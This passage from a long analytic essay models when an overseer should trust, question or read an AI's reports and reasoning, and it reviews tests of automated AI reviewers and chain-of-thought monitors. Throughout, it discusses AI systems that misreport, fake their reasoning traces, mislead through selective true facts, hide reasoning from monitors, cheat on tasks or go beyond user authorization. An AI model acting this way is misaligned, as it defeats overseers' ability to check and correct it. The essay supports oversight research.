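The size of this loss depends partly on the fact that Tong lets the robot go ahead or ask, but not cancel the pick on its own. Suppose the other kind of operator is the one with the empty crates, for whom the pick is worth +45. With a failing bracket, going ahead yields −397.5 on average and asking a coordinated operator yields −77.5, but cancelling would yield 0. A robot that could cancel would therefore not need to ask, whether or not the operator understood requests. Asking would be useful again if the other kind of operator gained more than 200 from the pick.

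Repeated picks can also correct the operator's belief. If she sees a stack topple or an item drop, she knows that the bracket was failing, since a sound one never causes either. A failing bracket has a 90 percent chance of causing one of these on each pick. When the evidence is weaker, learning from accidents can take much longer. Tong shows that the expected number of picks is at least L/η, where L is the distance from her prior to the threshold for blocking and η is the average evidence per pick, both in log-odds. An operator who starts at 5 percent and gains 0.1 per pick would need, on average, at least about 23 harmful picks before she started to block.

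The robot can shorten this by asking even when she will approve the current pick, if she takes the request into account from the next round on. A fixed policy of asking whenever the bracket is failing is better than never asking if b is above 0.12 divided by the weight of the next round relative to this one. At a weight of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.13.

### The cost of asking

Even an overseer who understands every request has limited time. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine three assumptions behind the original result: that the game happens once, that the human is rational, and that asking for her feedback has no downside. They find that small changes to these assumptions can produce an AI that won't accept correction. The last assumption is the easiest to analyze. When the overseer knows U, waiting gains the smaller of G and L, where G is the average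 benefit from the good cases and L is the average harm from the bad ones. If asking lowers the payoff by c, the AI should wait only if c is less than both G and L.

Under this rule, the AI should still ask about a very unlikely disaster if the harm is large enough to keep L above c, as long as G is above c too. Freedman and Gleave suggest that an AI which isn't fully correctable might still be close enough to avoid the most catastrophic outcomes. The calculation gives one reason to think so, but only if the AI's estimate of the disaster's probability is roughly right. The agent that followed Windows junctions into live files, for example, would have put L near zero.

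*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a longer game in which, at each step, the AI either acts or asks for permission, while the human either trusts it or oversees. The human can intervene only if the AI asks and she has chosen to oversee. The players share a payoff that includes a penalty for unsafe actions and smaller penalties for asking and overseeing. If any pairs of strategies avoid all unsafe actions, one of those pairs does so with the least oversight, and neither player alone can reduce the oversight further without allowing unsafe actions.

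They also prove that if the AI benefits by switching from asking to acting at some step, the switch can't make the human worse off. This follows immediately when the human and the AI have the same payoff. It also holds in some games where their payoffs differ, provided the AI shares any benefit the human gets from being asked more often. But the theorem assumes the human's current behaviour stays fixed. If she approves everything, an AI that stops asking makes her slightly better off by sparing her the interruptions, while the same unsafe actions go ahead. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the failure in Tong's warehouse.

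Overman and Bayati tested whether two players, an AI and a human, could learn when the AI should ask and when the human should oversee. They used 144 simulated tasks in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock. Some steps were safe. Others were risky, often because the user's instructions were incomplete. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the AI and the human, and each learned separately from the shared payoff. On average, the AI came to ask at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8 percent of risky steps and 2.7 percent of safe ones.

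So the players can learn to save requests for the steps that need them, at least when the penalties are known and they can safely repeat mistakes in training. The experiment gives little evidence about what an overseer needs to be told, because the overseer never had to judge the action. In the simulation, a risky step became safe whenever the AI asked and the other model chose to oversee.

### When the AI doubts the answer

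An AI may also have reason not to wait if the overseer makes mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the game to any belief about U and any pattern of human error. Let e be the chance that she blocks a good action and d the chance that she blocks a bad one. Compared with acting, asking loses e × G from good actions she wrongly blocks and saves d × L from bad actions she stops. The AI should act without asking if

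e × G > d × L.

An AI that is confident in its proposal has a large G and a small L, so even a low rate of overseer errors is enough to make acting without permission the better choice. In Neth's second version of the hotel example, Rob thinks U is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, which makes G 40.5 and L 0.5. If Alice's answer is equally likely to be misleading whether or not she wants the hotel, Rob should book without asking if that probability exceeds about 1.2 percent. The answer could mislead because of a noisy connection, or because Alice is lying or deceiving herself.

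Free information still wouldn't hurt Rob in this case, but waiting also commits Rob to obeying Alice's answer. With a 2 percent error rate, Rob expects about +2.8 from the booking even after Alice says no, because her "no" is fairly likely to be an error. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide, it would book either way and expect 40, the same as without asking. If it has to obey, it expects about 39.7. So an AI can value information and still refuse to defer, and Neth concludes that the link between the two is weaker than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest.

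Neth also objects that an AI may not value information. Good's theorem assumes that the AI maximizes expected payoff and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and any physical system can malfunction, so a sophisticated AI should give some probability to updating wrongly. However small that probability is, there is some decision in which the AI would do better to refuse free information.

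These arguments remove the guarantee but don't show that refusals would be common. Neth replies that one refusal could be enough if the action can't be undone, and that people often give misleading answers. The 1.2 percent threshold supports this concern, but it depends on how sure Rob is that the hotel is a good idea. With the first version of Rob's beliefs, where G is 18 and L is 8, Alice's answers would have to be misleading about 31 percent of the time before Rob stopped asking. This heavy dependence on the AI's prior belief is awkward for a proposal meant to spare designers from having to specify what people want.

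Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that Wängberg and colleagues model a person's mistakes as if she were trying to lower her own payoff. Benavoli and colleagues instead model a person of limited rationality, and the AI learns her values from her choices. They prove that the AI will remain under her supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about her values. An AI with a single best guess sets either G or L to zero, so it never gains by asking a person who makes mistakes.

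### As the AI comes to know more

An AI that gets better at inspecting code or reading sensors learns things the overseer doesn't know, but it won't necessarily ask permission less often. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a program. The AI sees how many bugs there are, but only the overseer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the two are equally likely.

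| The overseer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

If the AI can distinguish only "few" from "more than a few", it should ask the overseer when there are few and otherwise go ahead, for an average of 10/6. If an upgrade lets it tell all three apart, it should also ask when there are some, which raises the average to 11/6. It asks more often because it can now identify another case in which her knowledge matters. But if it also learned whether she was an expert, her observations would become redundant and it would never need to ask.

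The AI and the overseer might need only a dialog box with a command and two buttons to communicate. Garber and colleagues show that always waiting for permission is optimal if the AI has a different message for everything it might observe, but the number of messages this requires grows with the AI's knowledge. Far fewer can be enough. The AI could send a rule, such as "Permit on version 2.0, block on version 1.0." If the overseer can distinguish only two cases, there are only four possible rules. With n cases, the message needs at most n yes-or-no answers, one for each case. What the overseer privately knows that bears on her decision therefore limits the message's length, however much the AI knows.

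But the AI has to know the right ruling for each case, and if the cases include everything the overseer might value, a forecast would be shorter. With either kind of message, she also has to trust that the AI has written it correctly.

A designer could instead require the AI to wait whatever the payoffs. One reason to consider this, given by Garber and colleagues, is that the payoff in the model may not capture everything the overseer cares about, so the plan with the highest payoff isn't always the one she would want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single payoff with five ranked ones. Deference comes first, followed by keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing the task. The highest-ranked payoffs carry so much weight that no gain on the task can outweigh them. The paper proves that an AI with these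 payoffs accepts correction in the partially observable off-switch game. Benavoli and colleagues propose a similar absolute priority for an instruction to shut down.

If the AI must always wait for permission, how much the average payoff falls depends on what the AI can tell the overseer. In the File Deletion Game, it falls by 3/4 if the AI can't send messages, and not at all if the AI can name the code type.

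## When the AI's reasoning is worth reading

So far the AI has been honest and accurate, and the difficulty has been to decide what it should tell the overseer. On those terms, a short argument shows that she has no use for its reasoning:

1. The right ruling depends only on the action's consequences.
2. The AI's report gives those consequences and their probabilities correctly, for each case the overseer can tell apart.
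3. The overseer knows that the report is correct.

If all three premises hold, she expects the same value of U whether she reads the report alone or the reasoning as well. The reasoning can't change her ruling, so it is worth nothing to her. The argument is valid, so anyone who argues for reading the reasoning has to reject at least one premise.

### Authorization, motive and later rulings

An overseer might reject the first premise because she cares how the AI arrived at its proposal. Suppose an agent guesses a colleague's password, copies some sales figures and asks to send them to a manager. The figures are correct and the manager is entitled to see them, so sending them does no harm. The overseer may still want to block the message because nobody authorized the agent to open the file.

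This gives her little reason to read the reasoning. She can add "uses data the agent had no permission to open" to the list of outcomes and give it a value, and the first premise holds again. The report then has to include one more fact, which she can also find in the computer's access log.

Motive is harder, because no log records it. Two robots might propose the same harmless pick, one to fill an order and the other to find out how closely the operator checks. The forecasts are identical, so an overseer who objects to the second motive in itself would need to see some of the reasoning. Most people who ask about an AI's motives, though, presumably want to know what it will do next. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models which pretend to have desirable goals often reveal the pretence in their reasoning traces. A trace can therefore give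 an early sign of an AI's goals even if the action it proposes is harmless. This is a good objection to the first premise for anyone who will rule on the same AI's proposals again.

### Errors, omissions and conflicting aims

The second premise can fail in at least three ways. The AI may make an honest mistake, leave something out, or have a different goal from the overseer's and misreport on purpose.

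Reading the AI's reasoning can help catch an honest mistake if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from its evidence. Suppose the warehouse robot measures a sag of 9 millimetres in the shelf bracket, compares it with the limit for a stronger model and reports that the bracket is sound. An engineer who read the reasoning could catch this, though the operator probably couldn't. If the evidence is wrong, the reasoning usually contains the same error, as it presumably did in the accident with the Windows junctions.

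When the forecast leaves out a fact that the operator needs, the robot's reasoning may include that fact. For example, the robot may have noticed a risk but thought it too minor to mention. Adding the risk to the forecast would help the operator just as much, so the reasoning is useful here only because the robot chose the wrong facts to report.

The third premise is separate from the second because an accurate report is of little use to an overseer who has no reason to believe it. If she thinks the AI is probably unreliable, she may block good actions that it has described correctly.

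### How much the reasoning is worth when reliability is in doubt

Suppose the shelves in Tong's warehouse are older and 40 percent of the brackets are failing. A pick is still worth +430 with a sound bracket and −840 with a failing one. Without a report, the operator expects 0.6 × 430 − 0.4 × 840 = −78 from permitting the pick, so she blocks it.

The robot reports "clean" or "failing". With probability r it is reliable and always reports correctly. Otherwise it reports "clean" whatever the bracket's condition, perhaps because a sensor has broken or because its training rewarded completed picks. The operator doesn't know which kind of robot she has.

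If she reads only the report, she blocks when the robot says "failing". If she permits whenever it says "clean", she gains 0.6 × 430 = 258 from the sound brackets and loses 840 on each failing bracket that an unreliable robot calls clean, so she expects

258 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 840 = 336r − 78.

This is positive if r is above about 0.23. Below that, she does better to ignore the report and block everything.

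Now suppose she can tell from the reasoning which kind of robot it is. If it is reliable, she believes its report and expects 258. If it is unreliable, she learns nothing about the bracket from its report, so she blocks and gets 0. Her average is 258r, and subtracting what she gets from the report alone gives the value of the reasoning. That value is 78(1 − r) if r is above about 0.23 and 258r if it is below.

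| Chance that the robot is reliable | Report alone | Report and reasoning | Value of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.23 | 0 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 0.50 | 90 | 129 | 39 |
| 0.90 | 224.4 | 232.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.99 | 254.6 | 255.4 | 0.8 |

The robot's reasoning is worth little to the overseer if she is almost certain that the robot is reliable, or almost certain that it is unreliable, because she would believe or ignore it accordingly without reading the reasoning. If reading takes effort equivalent to 10, she should read only when r is between about 0.04 and 0.87.

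The value of reading the reasoning also depends on what the operator would do without a report. In Tong's version of the warehouse, only 30 percent of the brackets are failing and she expects +49 from permitting the pick. If she learned that the robot was unreliable, she would return to that estimate and still permit the pick, as she would after a report of "clean". Reading the reasoning is therefore worth nothing, whatever the value of r. Doubts about an AI's reliability are a reason to read its reasoning only if the overseer would block the action without the AI's assurance.

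Reasoning that reveals the bracket's condition is worth more than reasoning that reveals only the robot's reliability. If the overseer could learn the bracket's condition from the reasoning, and 40 percent of brackets fail, she would expect 258 from either kind of robot. At r = 0.9, that reasoning would be worth 33.6, compared with 7.8 for reasoning that reveals only reliability. A correct statement of the bracket's condition would be worth just as much, but an unreliable robot won't provide one.

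If the operator works with the same robot for a long time, she can use what she learns about its reliability more than once. Suppose r is 0.9, each pick is from a new shelf, and she reads the reasoning at the start. If she didn't read it, an unreliable robot would lose her 78 per pick on average until something toppled or fell after a "clean" report. That happens on 36 percent of its picks, so she would lose about 217 before finding out. Reading the reasoning once is therefore worth 0.1 × 217, or about 22, compared with 7.8 for a single ruling. If she never discovered the harm, as might happen with leaked data, the value would grow by 7.8 with every ruling.

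She might also come to trust the robot because of its record. In this example, one report of "failing" is enough to prove the robot reliable, because an unreliable robot never gives that report. But a robot with its own aims could truthfully report a few hazards on picks it didn't care about, then give a false report on one it did care about.

### When the reasoning comes from the same source

The calculation was based on the assumption that she can tell for certain which kind of robot she has by reading its reasoning. But the robot writes both the reasoning and the report, and if it is willing to falsify the report, it may also be willing to falsify the reasoning.

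Let f be the chance that an unreliable robot's reasoning looks like a reliable one's. If r is above 0.23, the reasoning is worth

78 × (1 − r) × (1 − f),

which falls to zero as f rises to one. At lower values of r, even occasional fakes can make it worthless. If r is 0.1, for instance, the reasoning is worth nothing once more than about 37 percent of fakes succeed, because she then has too little reason to trust a robot whose reasoning looks sound.

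She can also mistake a reliable robot's reasoning for an unreliable one's. If this happens with probability h, acting on her suspicion loses her 258 × r × h in good picks. At r = 0.9, this loss is greater than the benefit of catching every unreliable robot once h exceeds about 3.4 percent. An operator who finds a mostly reliable robot's reasoning confusing would do better to ignore it.

So the reasoning is worth reading only if it is harder to fake than the report, or if the overseer can check some of it. Economists have studied both conditions in models of people with conflicting interests.

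### Messages that cost nothing

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends her a message. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" if the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel show that the sender then divides the possible values of what it knows into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

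For example, suppose an AI knows what share of a folder the overseer should delete, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The AI would like her to delete 10 percentage points more than that. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the share deleted and the share they want. If she believed exact figures, the AI would add 10 to the true one, so she can't take them at face value. It can credibly tell her only whether the right share is below or above 30 percent, and she then deletes 15 or 65 percent. When the right share is exactly 30 percent, the AI wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to misreport on either side of 30.

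The AI could credibly distinguish seven intervals if it wanted only 1 point more than she does, but it could not credibly tell her anything if it wanted 25 points more. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar, if the sides settle on the most informative pattern available.

Advice from a biased AI is more useful when the overseer only has to permit or block. Suppose the action's value to her, U, is equally likely to be anything from −60 to 40, and only the AI knows it. Without advice she would block, and perfect advice would be worth 8 to her. If the AI gains an extra 10 whenever the action goes ahead, it recommends permitting whenever U is above −10. She should still follow the recommendation, which is worth 7.5 to her, because those actions average +15. With an extra gain of 30 the recommendation is worth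 3.5, and at 40 it is worthless because the AI recommends so many harmful actions that the average value falls to zero.

None of these numbers would change if the AI added a thousand pages of reasoning that it could write without effort. It would write whatever got the ruling it wanted, and an overseer who knew this would learn no more from the pages than from the word "permit". When an AI's aims differ from the overseer's, the length and detail of its account are not evidence by themselves.

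### What could make reasoning harder to falsify

Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, adds a second channel to Crawford and Sobel's model. The sender can still talk freely, but also sends a message in which misreporting is costly. An AI that gives the overseer a report and a reasoning trace is in a similar position. The second channel can help her only to the extent that lying in it is costly, and as that cost shrinks, the model approaches one with cheap talk alone.

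Falsifying a reasoning trace would interfere with the AI's own use of it. Korbak and colleagues explain that nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, in which any long enough chain of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text. On hard tasks, the trace serves as the model's working memory, so a model that filled it with an innocent story would have less room for the reasoning it needed. Developers also commonly reward a model only for its final answer, so it has had less training in making the trace look good than in making the answer look good. In practice, models that cheat or sabotage a task have often stated the plan openly in their traces, and some automated reviewers have caught more misbehaviour when they could read the traces.

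Neither protection is complete. A model may need the trace for some of its reasoning and still leave out the incriminating part. Planning a long cyberattack probably requires working memory, but an AI can report a failing bracket as "clean" without it. The first protection is therefore weakest for simple lies, which may be all an AI needs to get an action approved by an overseer who reads only its report.

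Developers can also weaken the second protection without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues list several ways this could happen:

- Developers might reward traces for being short, tidy or inoffensive, which teaches a model to write for its reader.
- Rewarding only the final answer for looking good may also change the trace, because the model uses many of the same internal parts to write both.
- With heavier training on results alone, a model's traces may drift away from readable English.
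- Newer designs may let models do long reasoning internally, without writing it down.

A model might also learn that someone reads its traces and deliberately disguise its reasoning. In the formula above, all of these can raise f, the chance that an unreliable AI's reasoning passes for a reliable one's. If traces drift into unreadable text, h can also rise, because an honest trace then looks suspicious. An overseer therefore needs some evidence of how the developer trained the model before she can judge how informative its reasoning is.

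### Checking a single fact

The overseer can do better if she has time to verify part of what the AI tells her. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who must accept or reject a request. The speaker always wants her to accept. Whether she should depends on several facts that only the speaker knows, and she can check just one of them.

One of their examples is easy to adapt to an AI agent. Suppose an agent asks to take a company's storage sites offline for repairs, one at a time. A database has two copies, each equally likely to be at site A, B or C, and the repairs are safe only if the copies are at different sites. Six of the nine possible arrangements are safe. The agent knows where both copies are, and the overseer has time to look up one.

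Looking up only one copy doesn't help her, because wherever she finds it, the other copy is still at the same site with probability one third. She therefore permits the repairs and is wrong a third of the time.

Now suppose she first asks the agent where each copy is. She then picks one of the two at random, looks it up, and permits the repairs only if the agent told the truth about it. If the copies are at different sites, the agent can tell the truth and always gets permission. If both are at site A, it has to lie about at least one, since she would block the repairs if it admitted they were together. If it lies about one, she catches it half the time, so her chance of a wrong ruling falls from 1/3 to 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

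Neither the agent's statement nor her check helps on its own, but together they halve her mistakes. A one-word recommendation wouldn't have worked, because it would have given her nothing specific to look up. This is a reason to ask an AI with doubtful aims for more than a decision-sufficient summary, although here the only extra information is two place names.

No rule with a single check can do better than 1/6. When the first copy is at A and the second is at B, looking up the first copy can't distinguish this arrangement from both copies being at A, and looking up the second can't distinguish it from both being at B. Whatever she does, her chances of a mistake in these three arrangements add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle. The same holds for A and C, and for B and C. Adding the three inequalities counts each unsafe arrangement twice, so her expected mistakes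 across the nine arrangements total at least 1.5, or one in six.

She must choose at random, because if the agent knew which copy she would look up, it could lie about the other. Under the best rule without randomness, the agent shows her a copy that isn't at site A, and she is wrong in two of the nine arrangements, when both copies are at B or both are at C.

In another of their examples, randomizing doesn't help the listener, but letting the speaker choose the evidence does. Each of two scores is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the listener should accept if they add up to at least 1. If she always checks the first score and accepts when it is at least 1/2, she is wrong a quarter of the time. If she lets the speaker choose which score to show and accepts when it is at least 2/3, she is wrong a sixth of the time.

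When there are two facts and the listener can check one, she can keep her chance of error to a third or less. If a share δ of requests are justified, she can reject everything and be wrong with probability δ, or check a fact at random and be wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. At least one of these is always 1/3 or less. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that in this case she doesn't have to commit to the best rule in advance, because she would want to follow it anyway given how the speaker responds to it. Their listener can't punish a lie. An overseer who could withdraw an agent's permissions after catching it in a lie would presumably hear fewer lies.

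### True statements chosen to mislead

An AI that can't lie may still be able to mislead by leaving things out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models of "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but can't state anything false. Suppose the robot is in that position, and 40 percent of the brackets are failing, with 30 percent rusted and 10 percent bent. The robot wants every pick to go ahead, so it tells the operator "The bracket isn't bent" whenever that's true.

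This is true of all the sound brackets and all the rusted ones. If she permits the pick when she hears it, she expects 0.6 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +6, so permitting is barely worthwhile. She would have expected 258 if she had known which brackets were sound, so she lost nearly all of the benefit even though every report she received was true.

She can get it back by announcing that she will block any pick unless the robot shows her that the bracket is neither bent nor rusted. A robot with a sound bracket can do that and now has a reason to. So an overseer who suspects an AI of selecting its evidence should name the facts she wants and treat silence about any of them as bad news. She has to know which facts to name, and a long reasoning trace might help her find out.

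The overseer can't always judge the rest of the evidence from the piece she receives. In *Selected Facts*, a sender chooses one fact to reveal to a receiver who cares about the average of several. The sender's best pattern of disclosure doesn't always reveal its strongest fact, so the receiver has to allow that the sender's case may be better than it looks.

### Blocking what the overseer can't follow

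Sometimes the overseer can't check a claim against the action at all. In an example from Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an AI outputs a string of zeros and ones, and how good the string is depends on whether the AI made it by applying a certain function to an input that begins with 111. The overseer can't tell this from the string, even if she is smarter than the AI. One attempted solution is to let her see the AI's thought process so that she can use everything the AI knows, but she must be able to make sense of that process.

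As a fallback, an overseer can block every action whose rationale she doesn't understand. The AI can then achieve only as much as she can evaluate, which may be acceptable for a while, especially if she can later use other AI systems to help her evaluate more.

How much this rule loses depends on how many good actions the overseer can follow. Suppose that in the warehouse with 40 percent failing brackets, the operator understands the robot's rationale for half of the good picks and is never fooled by a bad one. She then averages 129 per pick under the rule, compared with 336r − 78 if she believes the robot's reports. The rule is better if r is below about 0.62, and believing the reports is better above that. If she could follow the rationale for nine tenths of the good picks, the rule would be better up to about 0.92.

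That share is likely to fall as AI systems improve. A model can learn from huge amounts of data that an action works, but people may take a long time to discover why. Better tools might eventually let the overseer understand that action, but by then the AI will probably have found others that work for more complicated reasons. A developer who kept to the rule would give up all of these benefits and might lose out to competitors who didn't.

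The overseer could relax the rule and also permit actions that have worked well before, even if she doesn't understand why they worked. But this brings back the original problem, because the AI may know why an action only appeared to work. If an AI defends a computer network and she judges its methods by whether the intrusion alarm goes off, a method that disables the alarm would have a perfect record. People can fool themselves in this way too, but they would have to find such a method by accident, whereas training an AI to keep the alarm from going off is a search that favours such methods.

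She could instead ask the AI to explain each action. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested rewarding an AI both for the overseer's evaluation of its action and for how informative its explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that these two rewards conflict when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. In the warehouse, if the robot admitted that the bracket is failing, the operator's evaluation of the pick would fall from +430 to −840. A robot that was going to make that pick anyway would gain from admitting this only if the more informative explanation earned it more than 1,270 in extra reward.

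An AI with a hidden aim might also look for plans that serve the aim and have an ordinary explanation. It would never propose anything confusing, so the rule wouldn't stop it, and a fluent explanation might persuade a person who had been right to doubt the plan. The rule would instead block complicated actions, including those of an honest AI.

The word "understand" is also hard to apply, because an overseer understands some consequences of every action and not others. If she blocked every action that might have an unforeseen consequence, she would block everything. A more workable standard is that she should know whatever the AI knows about how good or bad the action is. This is much less than a full account, but when she can't trust the AI to pick out the relevant facts, she may have to search a full account for them.

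Some researchers apply a version of the rule in training, before the AI proposes any real actions. David Lindner of Google DeepMind described one such method, MONA, on the podcast AXRP (2025). Developers normally reward an AI for the eventual results of a series of steps, which can teach it to pursue plans that nobody else understands. Under MONA, they reward each step separately, for its immediate result and for how good the plan behind it seems to a human. The AI can still learn long-term plans that people understand and approve of, but it gains nothing in training from a plan whose benefit they can't foresee. This removes the incentive for many harmful plans, and for good ones that are too complicated for people to follow.

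## Tests of AI reviewers with more and less information

An AI reviewer is a model that rules on another model's actions or flags them for a person to check. It can read in seconds a record that would take a developer an hour, so saving reading time is a weaker reason to shorten the reports it is given. Real reviewers sometimes do better with less information, although an ideal reader, to which Good's theorem would apply, could take the full account and ignore whatever it didn't need. In the experiments so far, how much information reviewers need depends largely on whether the harm is visible in the action itself.

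### Harm that shows in the action

The automated permission check in Claude Code deliberately limits what its reviewer sees. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer is a language model that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands the agent wants to run). It doesn't see the agent's messages or reasoning, or tool outputs such as the contents of files and web pages.

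Anthropic had two reasons for leaving these out. The agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had already approved the action. Files and web pages can also contain planted instructions, which can't influence a reviewer that never reads them.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs on real "overeager" actions, in which an agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The reviewer did worse when it could also read the agent's prose and the tool results. When it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

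The result with tool calls alone fits the earlier distinction between the probabilities of outcomes and their values. A command is good evidence of what will happen, and the user's messages are the best evidence of what she wants. Without those messages, the reviewer can tell that a command deletes a code branch but not that she asked for the deletion.

The result with the longer record is harder to reconcile with the theory, since an ideal reader could have ignored the extra material. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes the ruling less susceptible to the agent's framing. It reports the direction of these effects but not their size. The test set contained only 52 actions, so a small difference could be due to chance.

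The reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and it is told to block if in doubt. If that answer is to block the action, it reads the same input again and reasons in writing before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
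| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the wrong blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worthwhile as long as a missed overeager action is less than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. After a wrong block, the agent usually just has to try another way, so losing a production database would be much worse than 780 wrong blocks. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with this check on high-stakes infrastructure. The 17 percent figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

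In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then tries a force-push, which overwrites the existing history of the code. The reviewer accepts the request as permission even though it doesn't mention force-pushing.

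A full account would probably not have prevented this mistake. The reviewer already had the user's words and the command, and the agent's reasoning would presumably have contained the same generous reading of the request. The reviewer lacked the user's answer to a direct question, which no record of the agent's work contains.

Leaving out the tool results makes some actions harder for the reviewer to judge. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out the tool results protects the reviewer from instructions planted in them.

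### Facts about the destination and the files at risk

Even when the harm lies in the action itself, it may depend on a fact that the command leaves out. For example, sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one could be a serious leak. By August 2026, Anthropic had begun giving the reviewer some of these facts. Before the agent sends code anywhere, the reviewer is told whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work runs, the reviewer gets the repository's current status, which shows what the command would affect.

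These facts take up very little space, and each can reverse a ruling. They also describe the user's files and accounts directly, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on what the agent says about them.

A test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, suggests that the extra facts help. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the ones that got past the reviewer. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context of this kind. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The changes also included new rules about handling data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra facts alone.

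In Anthropic's tests, giving the reviewer a few chosen facts seems to have improved its rulings, while showing it the agent's prose and tool results made them worse. The two comparisons used different cases, and neither included rulings by people. In a separate study, however, the reviewer blocked many more of the dangerous commands than human testers did.

### Harm that does not show in the action

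A reviewer can see from the command itself that deleting a database is dangerous, but a score of 7 out of 10 for a job applicant looks the same whether the model weighed the applicant's experience or was swayed by an irrelevant remark. To judge the score, the reviewer may need the reasoning trace.

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed a broad set of tests for AI reviewers and compared reviewers that saw only the trace, only the actions, or all the messages. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the three types of test in the set. In the first, the researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the reviewer has to say whether the change influenced the answer. In the second, the model gives a correct answer, and the reviewer looks for evidence of a valid route to it. In the third, the reviewer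 looks for misbehaviour, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

Where researchers have made this comparison, the trace has generally helped. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and others in which reviewers caught more cheating by coding agents when they saw the agents' traces than when they saw only actions and outputs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that reviewers did much worse when they saw only a small model's actions than when they saw its trace or everything. The model runs its text through the same layers several times. In some examples, as the number of passes rose, its final answer got shorter and no longer mentioned the link to a hint in the prompt, though its trace still did.

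These results favour reading the trace, but many of the tests measure whether a reviewer can say why a model gave an answer, and the model's reasoning naturally helps with that. An overseer has to decide whether to accept the answer. She needs to know its cause mainly when she can't check the answer, or when she will rely on the same model again and the next hint may be wrong.

The usual score for these tests can also make a reviewer look better than it is. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 30 percent of runs without a hint and in 60 percent of runs with one. Out of 100 runs with the hint, 60 produce the answer, but the hint may have caused only 30 of these. If the reviewer reports the hint's influence in 30 of the 60, it may have caught every answer that the hint caused, or none of them. The usual score gives the reviewer full marks in either case, as if it had caught them all.

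Fu and colleagues prove that this score is an upper limit on the reviewer's true success rate, and they calculate the matching lower limit, which in this example is zero. The two are equal only if the model never gives the answer without the hint. Guan and colleagues derived equivalent limits in an October 2026 note. When Fu and colleagues trained models to write more openly about such influences, scores based on either limit generally rose. But for one small model and one kind of hint, the upper-limit score rose by 12 points while the lower-limit score fell by 6.

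### Influences missing from the trace

The trace helps only if the model writes down what influenced it. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested how often models do this. They gave seven models the same tasks with and without a nudge, a detail that shouldn't affect the answer but often did. In the explicit version, the prompt told the model to act on the nudge and hide doing so. In the implicit version, the nudge was only a passing remark or a pattern in the examples.

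The tasks covered four kinds of work:

- In everyday choices, such as which flight to book, a remark might mention that one airline had faced criticism over its labour practices.
- In ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing, a patient might mention that Mercury was in retrograde, or a poet might be vegan.
- In very hard multiple-choice questions, the correct answers in the worked examples all appeared in a consistent position.
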